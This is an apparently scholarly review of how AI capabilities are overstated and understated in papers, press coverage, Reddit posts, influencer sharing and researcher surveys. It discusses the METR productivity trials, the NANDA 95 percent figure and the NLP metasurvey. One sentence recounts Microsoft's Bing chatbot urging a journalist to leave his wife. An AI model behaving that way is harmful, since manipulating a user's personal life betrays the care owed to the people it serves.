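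The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the gap shrank to 3.83 points, and in the 746 papers that gave a date it was 3.52. The gap stayed above zero under every assumption they tried. It dipped in 2024 but widened overall, by about 4 points a year.

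They also estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and that this is becoming more common. In these papers, the researchers themselves make the generalisation, before anyone cites their work. A journalist or doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell which models were tested.

Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the best ones than papers with positive conclusions did, so critics don't seem to be picking weak models to make AI look bad. Old failures are still more misleading than old successes because, as Bowman explains, developers try to keep each success in the next model and remove each failure. A success from 2024 probably still holds, while a failure from 2024 may not. Researchers also report many failures. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more than 30 percent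 of papers about LLMs in early 2025 concerned their limitations.

None of these studies reran the old tests on new models, so they can't show how many of the published failures have disappeared. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point when they write that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth".

### Whether playing systems down prevents harm

Researchers who worry about harm may want to stress what a system can't do, hoping that fewer companies will use it. Bowman argues that this can backfire. Suppose a company sorts job applications with a language model that works quickly but treats some groups of applicants unfairly. Researchers tell the company that the model doesn't understand language, but the company can see that the model does the job, so it stops trusting the researchers. When they later correctly report the unfair treatment, the company, which isn't harmed by it,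 has less reason to listen.

Bowman presents this as reasoning about how people behave and has no experiment to support it. There are at least two serious objections.

A critic's slight exaggeration can offset company hype only if the same people hear both and settle on something in between. A buyer who tries the product doesn't need either, and a regulator who discovers that researchers slant their results will discount the accurate ones too. Companies do reach more people than critics, and Bowman grants that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the press, which researchers can hardly control. This suggests that underclaiming in research papers misleads fewer people than company publicity does.

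The other objection is that old systems stay in use. Gabashvili, for example, warns that a model isn't necessarily retired when its successor is released. A hospital that still runs a model from 2024 needs to know how that model fails, and a paper about a newer one may not help. This is a good reason to study old models, but also to name them, because the hospital can't tell from a statement about "AI" whether its system is affected.

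Bowman's argument assumes that people who use a system can see whether it works, but they can be badly wrong about that.

### The trial that found programmers were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

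Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to shorten tasks by about 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by about 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons. The programmers knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and repairing the rest.

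Becker and colleagues warned readers not to conclude from their results that AI tools usually fail to help programmers. They thought the tools might be a big help to people starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to do better even in the setting they had studied.

Many retellings omit these limits. Luccioni and LaCroix's undated "19 percent slower" comes from this trial. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, Birchtree's blogger remembered the trial as showing that developers who used AI "were 20% slower than those who didn’t". This leaves out the date, the developers' experience and their familiarity with the code. It also changes the comparison, because METR compared tasks the same developers did with and without AI, not two groups of developers.

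### What happened when METR tried again

In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning programmers were 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new programmers were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero effect.

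METR called the data unreliable, mainly because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. An experiment that loses such tasks loses the largest savings, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably higher than its estimate. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off.)

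An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a 6 percent speed-up overall but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If those tasks gained the most, leaving some of them out would lower the average speed-up.

People soon misreported the new result in the opposite direction. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned of posts claiming that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost. That number came from ten people, and METR described its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. Others reported the trial accurately. Dubach gave both intervals and the reasons for doubt, and concluded that the original slowdown was valid for its setting but "not a current verdict" on experienced programmers.

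Narrow results can also mislead in the optimistic direction. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished a task 56 percent faster than those without it. The task was to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Becker and colleagues point out that this is unlike most software work and probably similar to many examples in the model's training data. The claim that AI makes programmers 56 percent faster generalizes too far from one study, as does the claim that it makes them 19 percent slower.

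Asking programmers directly doesn't settle whether AI makes them faster. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But programmers in the 2025 trial believed they were 20 percent faster when they were 19 percent slower. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that mistake. Their caution may be justified, or they may be applying a 2025 finding to tools that have changed.

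### The 95 percent that got "zero return"

METR's researchers stated their limits clearly and other people dropped them. In the most quoted figure about AI in business, the exaggeration began in the original report. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) opens with the claim that, despite $30–40 billion of investment, "95% of organizations are getting zero return". (NANDA is a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops ways for AI agents to work together.)

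The later figures, which cover AI tools built or bought for a specific business task, don't support that claim. Of the organisations studied, 60 percent had evaluated such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into production. The 95 percent therefore includes 40 percent that had never evaluated a tool, 40 percent that had evaluated one without running a pilot, and only 15 percent that had run a pilot that didn't reach production. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four put a tool into production.

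"Zero return" is also wrong because the NANDA team counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. Smaller or unmeasured gains did not count. General chatbots did much better. About 83 percent of their pilots led to use, and workers at over 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work.

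The evidence is also thin. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the NANDA team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. The team described its deployment figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews, not company records. If those figures came from 52 organisations, 5 percent would be about three, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 percent.

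Press reports used the figure to describe different things. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 percent of pilot programs achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", a much harder test than reaching production, and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Virtualization Review's headline was about failed investments. THE Journal's headline, *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025), was about organisations, although the article included the finding that individual workers benefited from flexible tools.

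Another survey from the same year was less bleak. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reported that 31 percent of the AI uses it studied had reached full production, twice the share in 2024, but that only one initiative in four was achieving the expected return on growth. ISG is a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting technology, and it counted uses that companies had already prioritized, so its sample is skewed towards successes. Its 31 percent is still closer to NANDA's one in four than to the famous 5 percent.

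The NANDA team blamed the failures behind its 95 percent figure on tools that don't remember or learn, not on AI in general. It recommended AI agents that do, which is the kind of system its own project supports. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but anyone who quotes the 95 percent as a neutral verdict on AI is also repeating part of an argument for buying more AI.

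## Measurements of news coverage and online forums

Journalists interpreted the 95 percent figure in several ways, but a handful of articles can't show how the press usually covers AI. To find out, researchers have sorted thousands of articles by subject, tone and wording. None of them checked the articles against what the systems could do, so their counts don't show whether the coverage was accurate.

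### News before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They excluded paywalled sites such as The New York Times.

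The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many, though the researchers call this a tenfold rise in their abstract. A program then labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames, which are standard descriptions of a situation and the roles in it. For example, the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" contains the frame Warning, in which the artists are the speaker and the images are part of the topic. The researchers chose 19 frames related to danger, such as Warning, Catastrophe and Theft, and counted how often each appeared.

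The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Some of that rise may only reflect a one-third increase in the average number of mentions per article, which gave danger frames more chances to appear. Danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and this measure doesn't rise just because articles mention AI more often. The share of Warning frames tripled.

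A sentence that mentions danger can describe AI preventing it, for example by catching fraud, so two people read 200 sentences that mentioned danger from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Chance can't explain a shift that large in samples of 200.

The researchers describe the later coverage as more cautious and even alarmist. "Cautious" fits much of it better, because many of the later sentences were about particular harms, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, which the new chatbots did make easier. The sentences that best fit "alarmist" were about unspecified threats from AI, and their share roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide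 range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 percent, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have led to much more talk of superintelligence on ordinary news sites.

The comparison can't show that ChatGPT alone changed the tone. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models came out in March 2023, so the later period includes any coverage of it.

### The tone of coverage around the world

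Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found much more positive coverage. They collected 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. A program grouped similar articles into 100 clusters, which the researchers sorted by hand into ten topics. The two largest were corporate technology, with 4,798 articles, and regulation and security, with 4,031. Another program rated the tone of 66 percent of the articles as neutral and 28 percent as positive, which leaves about 6 percent negative. Business articles were generally positive, while those on regulation and security averaged around neutral or below.

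The rating program is a weak point because it was trained on tweets, and even on tweets it was right only about 74 percent of the time. The choice of sources probably matters more. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 3,076 of the articles. If every one of those was positive, the rest of the collection would be about 18 percent positive and 7 percent negative. Press releases could therefore account for a large part of the favourable tone, but not all of it. American local and specialised outlets, the group that includes the two wires, were the most positive, and American national newspapers were the least positive.

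These results are compatible with the rise in danger coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues measured a change over one year on popular websites, while Xian and colleagues rated whole articles from a more commercial mix of sources. An article that praises a bank's new chatbot and spends one sentence on fraud could count as positive in Xian and colleagues' study and as containing danger in Ryazanov and colleagues'.

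Whether the coverage is unusually negative depends on how the same newspapers cover everything else. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from the same search that weren't mainly about AI. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and rated its tone.

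An estimated 33.1 percent of the North American outlets' articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But the North American outlets were even more negative about other subjects, at 40.8 percent. Their stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than stories elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers controlled for tone.

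Piper and Pearman take this as a sign that most of the caution comes from the news's general tendency to be negative. That is plausible, but adjusting for tone may remove some of the caution they wanted to measure, since a story about a dangerous chatbot is negative because of the danger. The comparison with other subjects doesn't depend on this adjustment, but its 4,000 other articles came from a search for "AI" and aren't a sample of all news.

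### Who gave ChatGPT's publicity its themes

Finding out who introduced an idea requires reading the sources closely and in order, because counting frames doesn't show it. For *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, Bareis (2026) read archived websites for six chatbots, public statements by 17 well-known figures in technology, and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024.

Bareis found four themes. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page invited users to "Ask me anything!", although the early version couldn't look things up and often got facts wrong. Users and reporters then focused on the chatbots' strange behaviour. The Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The press also described a battle between the big technology companies. The last theme, which peaked with the open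 letters of 2023, was AI as either humanity's salvation or its possible end.

The battle theme is the best evidence that journalists do more than repeat what companies tell them. Bareis judged that The Times emphasized it more than the companies' chief executives did. One headline was "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever". But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". Executives used the theme too, however. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said "the race starts today" when he launched the new Bing in February 2023.

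Close reading can show that a theme appeared and where, but not how common it was. Searches of The Times for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot" returned 866 results, including duplicates. Bareis chose the 86 articles from these results by hand and reports no check by a second reader.

Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, then counts the warnings of researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as hype, which assumes they are implausible without weighing the evidence for them. Bareis's claim that everything an LLM produces is "always fictional" is also too broad, because a chatbot that gives the right date for a battle has given a true answer, however it arrived at it.

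Bareis recommends ignoring people who hype technology, because even criticism brings them attention. But ignoring them can let their claims last longer. OpenAI's claim about the ten Erdős problems disappeared within days because Thomas Bloom answered it publicly.

### What the press adds to company promises

Thais describes journalists who repeat what companies tell them because they can't check it. The measurements support this for part of the press. Wires publish press releases as companies write them, and the group of outlets that includes them was the most positive in the global study. But national newspapers were less positive than the wires, and the share of coverage about danger rose just as AI became a commercial success. Neither would be likely if the whole press worked as Thais describes.

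Newspapers can also spread a company's message by repeating its warnings about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words such as "CEO" and "president" became more common in sentences about AI after ChatGPT's release, rising from 0.6 to 1.1 percent of frames. They didn't record who gave each warning, so some of the added coverage of AI's dangers may have come from companies, as one would expect from the idea of criti-hype, and some from their critics.

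A few people can have a large effect on what the public reads. Ryazanov and colleagues describe an earlier study of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space and experts from industry had an advantage over academics. In another collection, drawn from four outlets, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles.

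Praise and alarm often appear in the same newspapers. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, examined 55 articles touching on ChatGPT and education that The Economist and Canada's The Globe and Mail had published by May 2023. Of these, 27 described AI as having overwhelming abilities, 19 expressed vulnerability, fear or existential risk, 18 predicted job losses, and 6 described AI as if it were a person. The sample is small, and Pedersen looked for sensational language without a category for measured reporting, so the counts can't show how much of the coverage was hype.

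Pedersen also argues that hype helped get students to use ChatGPT. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT saved them time, as she herself reports.

### Papers that influencers share on X

Publicity might also change which papers researchers read and cite. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts that share new machine learning papers with large audiences, those of Aran Komatsuzaki and AK. The data cover more than 8,000 papers and tweets from December 2018 to October 2023. For each shared paper, the researchers looked for a similar one that neither account had shared.

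They matched the papers on nine characteristics:

- the year and the place of publication
- whether the paper was free to read
- the number of authors
- the first author's citations and h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
- the highest citation count and h-index among all the authors
- the topic, which a program judged from the title and abstract

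Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls. For papers that Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are 1.7 and 2.6, which the researchers describe as two to three times.

Matched papers may still differ in characteristics that were not used for matching. AK and Komatsuzaki choose which papers to share, and if they are good at spotting papers that people will want to use, those papers would get more citations even if nobody saw the tweets.

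Suppose 1,000 papers match on all nine characteristics. A hundred of them contain a useful tool and get 40 citations each, and the other 900 get 10 each. An influencer shares 100 papers, half of them with useful tools, and sharing has no effect on citations. The shared papers average 25 citations and the rest about 12 because the influencer picked a higher proportion of useful papers, but the comparison makes sharing appear to have doubled citations.

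Weissburg and colleagues tried to rule this out with the scores that conference reviewers had given. They found scores for 939 of their 7,222 pairs, and the shared papers scored about the same as the controls. They also used the scores to adjust their estimate, with a formula that amounts to

effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

C is the share of papers with high citation counts, and R is the share with high review scores. The subscript 1 refers to shared papers and 0 to controls. Without the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations. The adjusted estimates were smaller but still above zero.

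The formula removes the influence of factors that raise citations and review scores equally, but not of those that raise citations more. For example, reviewers could easily give the same score to two sound papers even if only one will be widely used. The researchers list novelty and hype among the factors they couldn't measure directly, and a laboratory's own publicity could attract both the influencer's attention and the citations.

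An experimenter could avoid the problem by choosing at random which papers to tweet. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials from other fields, neither of which found a significant effect on citations. AK and Komatsuzaki have many more followers than the accounts in earlier research, and machine learning researchers use X more, so their tweets may still increase citations. Even then, the study would show only that attention attracts citations. It would not show whether exaggeration does, because nobody rated how accurately the tweets described the papers.

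### What people write on Reddit

Katta (2025), in *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit*, collected 10,733 entries from chosen Reddit threads about ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar systems. A program called VADER, which scores text mainly by looking up each word in a fixed list, rated 54 percent of the entries positive, 25.8 percent negative and 20.2 percent neutral.

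Word lists often misclassify this kind of writing. Katta takes the frequent use of "like" as a sign that users are interested and optimistic. But people also write "it talks like a robot", and VADER would probably score that complaint as praise because "like" is a positive word on its list. It would also miss the sarcasm in "Great, it invented another court case". VADER doesn't identify what a feeling is about either, so it could score a post as positive about ChatGPT when the writer is happy to have gone back to Google.

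Katta reports that VADER correctly classified 97.7 percent of a separate set of comments that people had labelled, while five other methods got 66 to 72 percent right. Katta reports no accuracy check on the Reddit entries that the 54 percent figure describes.

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou used a better method on a much larger collection, 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits. They used an LLM to classify the writer's attitude to the model in posts that mentioned only one model. Its classifications agreed well with those of three people on 150 posts. Twenty percent of the posts were positive and 38 percent were negative.

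*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people trusted generative AI. Crowd workers labelled 2,690 posts, five people to a post, and the researchers used the labels to build a classifier for the rest. Trust modestly outweighed distrust. The workers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers discarded 463 posts, mainly because no three workers chose the same label. They therefore trained the classifier on the clearer posts but applied it to unclear ones too, so the modest lead for trust could easily result from labelling errors.

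| Study | Material | Who or what judged the posts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katta | 10,733 entries from chosen threads | A word list | 54% positive, 26% negative |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits, November 2022 to June 2025 | A classifier based on crowd workers' labels | Slightly more trust than distrust |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits, October 2022 to December 2025 | An LLM checked against people | 20% positive, 38% negative |

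The results differ partly because they answer different questions. For example, someone can complain about message limits and still trust the answers. The results also come from different material, and people are probably more likely to start a new post when something has gone wrong. Nobody has run all three methods on the same posts, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 54 and 20 percent comes from the word list.

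The changes over time are more informative than the totals, because each comparison uses a single method. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 to 46 percent between late 2022 and late 2025. The negative share for Anthropic fell from 49 to 27 percent in the last two of those years. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, users praised the engineering but complained about censorship and reliability, and the negative share jumped by 16 percentage points.

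Much of this anger was about products, not capability claims. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, many users objected that they had lost something they depended on. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe a separate analysis of about 1,500 posts on X, by a researcher named Lai, in which some users felt they had lost a friend. Those users were angry because they valued the old model, so counting their posts as dismissal of AI would be wrong. OpenAI's promises of new abilities did shape the discussion of GPT-4o, much as the sociology of expectations would predict.

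None of the three studies covers Hacker News or Bluesky, and none can measure the opinions of the many people who read without posting. If a small group writes most of the posts, the totals will mainly reflect that group's views, as in the example of the 100 researchers.

### Whether extreme claims spread further

None of these studies tested whether extreme claims about AI spread further than qualified ones. Individual cases such as Matt Shumer's essay, with its reported 80 million views, are not enough to show that they do. A direct test would need many pairs of posts about the same result, one qualified and one not, from accounts with similar numbers of followers. The nearest evidence comes from research on other subjects.

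In *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018), Patro, Baruah and colleagues studied health news using an existing collection of 462 press releases from leading British universities in 2011, the journal papers behind them and 668 news articles. Earlier researchers had rated how strongly each document stated its main claim on a seven-point scale, from no mention of a relationship, through "is associated with" and "might cause", to "causes". An article counted as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the journal paper, gave stronger advice, or presented research on animals or cells as research on people.

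By this measure, some outlets exaggerated in more than 60 percent of their articles, and some universities exaggerated in more than half of their press releases. Among 14,686 tweets that linked to the articles, those about exaggerated articles averaged 0.21 retweets and the rest averaged 0.17.

The difference is about four extra retweets for every hundred tweets, and the team doesn't report whether chance could explain it. The articles' subjects could explain it, because stories about lifestyle and childhood were the most exaggerated and may be popular anyway. People who often shared exaggerated news also got fewer retweets per tweet than those who rarely did, despite having more followers.

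*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) covers misleading posts on any subject. The least believable posts got more likes and impressions than the more believable ones. Since all the posts were misleading, this comparison can't show how exaggerated claims do against careful ones. Some of the attention may also have come from people sharing absurd posts to laugh at them.

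The coding method from the health study would work for AI research. Coders could rate how strongly a paper states its result, then rate the company's announcement and the headlines on the same scale, and count how often people share each version.

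## Surveys of AI researchers

Most news articles and posts come from people who want to publish their views, but surveys can also reach researchers who say little in public. A few surveys have asked respondents to guess what their colleagues think.

### How a metasurvey works

In a metasurvey, respondents give their own view and predict what share of their colleagues agree. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their own profession this way. Michael, Holtzman, Bowman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to natural language processing (NLP) in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They worried that false beliefs about colleagues' views waste effort. A junior researcher may avoid an important topic because they wrongly expect reviewers to look down on it, and an author may spend pages defending a position that most readers already accept.

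For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They could also say that the question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough, and the team left those answers out of its percentages. After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of their colleagues would agree at least weakly, by choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. The team averaged these predictions, counting each as the midpoint of its range.

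Respondents who picked a range at random would average 50 percent. An average near 50 percent can therefore come from respondents who know that their colleagues are evenly split, or from respondents who don't know what their colleagues think.

### History: the NLP Community Metasurvey (2022)

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition.

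One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Only 17 percent agreed, but respondents predicted on average that 47 percent would. Another statement was that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51 percent agreed, and the average prediction was 49 percent.

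| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
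| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The 30-point gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. It is direct evidence of a distorted debate because it compares what researchers believed about their colleagues' views with what those colleagues answered. This error doesn't depend on whether scaling would work. A researcher who thought half the field held the view could have spent a lot of time arguing against a position that one in six held.

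The language-understanding question gives no such evidence. Researchers were divided about it, and on average they expected to be.

The 49 percent is weaker evidence of accurate beliefs than it looks, because random guesses would have produced nearly the same average. An average prediction can also be accurate when individual predictions are far off. For example, 41 percent of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average prediction was about right, but 31 percent had predicted that no more than a fifth of their colleagues would agree.

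Guessing could also have pulled the average prediction about scaling up towards 50. But if everyone who wasn't guessing had chosen the correct range, more than nine in ten respondents would have had to guess at random to produce an average of 47. The field would still have false sociological beliefs in that case, though they would come from ignorance rather than from publicity.

Respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues held two views that compete with scaling. Half agreed that language structure taken from linguistic theory would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent said the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. The average predictions were 12 to 19 points too low. Random guesses would have been right on average for statements that split the field in half, so respondents did lean towards thinking that their colleagues favoured scale. Michael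 and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling didn't reflect the field's views. Conference programmes full of large models could also have made scaling seem more popular among researchers than it was, without any hype.

Respondents also overestimated each other's pessimism. Of those surveyed, 89 percent agreed that NLP had been good for the world, but the average prediction of that share was more than 15 points lower. More confident respondents were no more accurate. Those who were completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who were only slightly confident.

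### Who answered, and what Twitter did to the answers

Thirty-seven percent of the respondents came through Twitter, more than through any other channel, and about three quarters of the sample either posted about NLP there or followed people who did. Twitter users' views may differ from those of other researchers, and their predictions may reflect what they had read on Twitter. Researchers who don't use Twitter might have predicted more accurately, in which case the gap for the whole field would be smaller than 30 points.

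The scaling predictions could have been right about the field if non-respondents were much more favorable to scaling than respondents. For 47 percent of all 6,323 researchers to agree, about 49 percent of non-respondents would have had to agree, nearly three times the rate among respondents. That seems unlikely, but a survey answered by one researcher in twenty can't rule it out.

The sample also overrepresented the United States, which supplied 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. This affected the result on language understanding, because 61 percent of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31 percent of those in Europe. If the United States had supplied 35 percent of the sample, overall agreement would have been about 46 percent instead of 51, still close to the predicted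 49 percent.

Michael and colleagues argue that a sample with many Twitter users is useful for studying public debate, since much of the debate takes place on Twitter. That is reasonable, but it means the results describe the field less well than they describe researchers who follow the debate.

The majority could also have been wrong about scaling. Their answer was partly a forecast for the rest of the century. Developers have since added new methods, such as the training that produces reasoning models, so people will disagree about whether later successes came from scaling up what existed in 2022.

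### Later attempts at the prediction method

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) later used the prediction method in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers about whether AI would ever have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that such a system would exist by 2034. Their median answer was 25 percent, but they guessed that their colleagues' median would be 50 percent. Others estimated the year by which the probability would reach 50 percent. Their median answer and their guess about their colleagues were both 2050.

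The researchers therefore misjudged their colleagues' views by 25 points when asked one way and not at all when asked another. Their wrong guess was 50 percent, which is also what someone who didn't know might say. Michael and colleagues had asked for predictions in only one form, so another form might have produced a smaller gap on scaling.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to predict how their own group would answer a question about what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed. Experts in AI research and policy guessed 53.9 percent, and their group's median answer was 57.5 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Few people argue about that forecast in public, so publicity probably did little to distort the experts' guesses.

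Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. About 71 percent disagreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent. More respondents chose ants than LLMs from a list of things that might count as intelligent.

Højer and colleagues also asked respondents how widely they thought other researchers shared their notion of intelligence. About 45 percent thought that more of their colleagues would agree with them than disagree, 35 percent were unsure, and 20 percent thought they were in a minority. Yet more than 80 percent had picked the same three criteria for intelligence (generalization, adaptability and reasoning), which suggests that some respondents underestimated how much they agreed. The survey didn't ask for a percentage, so the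 size of any underestimate can't be measured. Respondents who picked the same three criteria could also still disagree about other aspects of intelligence.

Views varied with career stage. About 77 percent of senior researchers said the systems were not intelligent, while 56 percent of students thought they were. A professor and a student who each judged the field by their own friends could form opposite ideas of what most researchers think.

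None of these surveys repeated the scaling question, so they don't show whether the 30-point gap has closed.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who responded, about two thirds worked mainly in academia and 53 percent were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

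*AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in an AAAI report, includes survey results on hype. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and 36 percent, or about 171 people, chose this one. Of those who answered, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 90 percent said that the mismatch was hindering research. The 90 percent is made up of 74 percent who said that hype drives the directions of research, 12 percent who said that theoretical work was suffering, and 4 percent who said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

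People who worry about hype are more likely to choose to answer questions about it, and AAAI warns readers about this bias. The 79 percent is about 28 percent of everyone who took the survey. If those who skipped these questions had been evenly split, the overall figure would have been about 60 percent.

The wording may also have raised the numbers. AAAI asked, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which assumes that a mismatch exists and does harm. The question about perception also didn't specify whose perception, or whether it was too high or too low. AAAI took the answers to mean that people overrate AI. Most respondents probably meant that, but someone who thought the public underrated AI would have had to give the same answer.

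The AAAI survey recorded opinions about distortion, whereas the metasurvey measured a distortion. This difference matters most for the 74 percent figure. Researchers can see their colleagues moving to LLMs, but they can't easily tell whether the colleagues moved because of publicity or because the models work. Respondents' jobs may also affect their answers. In the 2022 metasurvey, 82 percent of academics said that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of respondents in industry. AAAI's respondents were mostly academics.

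AAAI also asked about five things the research community could do.

| Proposed initiative | Support |
|---|---|
| Educate the public, the press and investors about the variety of AI techniques | 87% |
| Fact-check claims about AI | 78% |
| Hold public debates and publish the recordings | 74% |
| Rate the maturity of AI on several tasks every year | 61% |
| Keep a repository of predictions about AI and check them regularly | 59% |

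The last figure doesn't match AAAI's own breakdown of 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed, which adds up to 69 percent. Either way, more respondents supported teaching the public than keeping a record that could show researchers, as well as companies, to be wrong.

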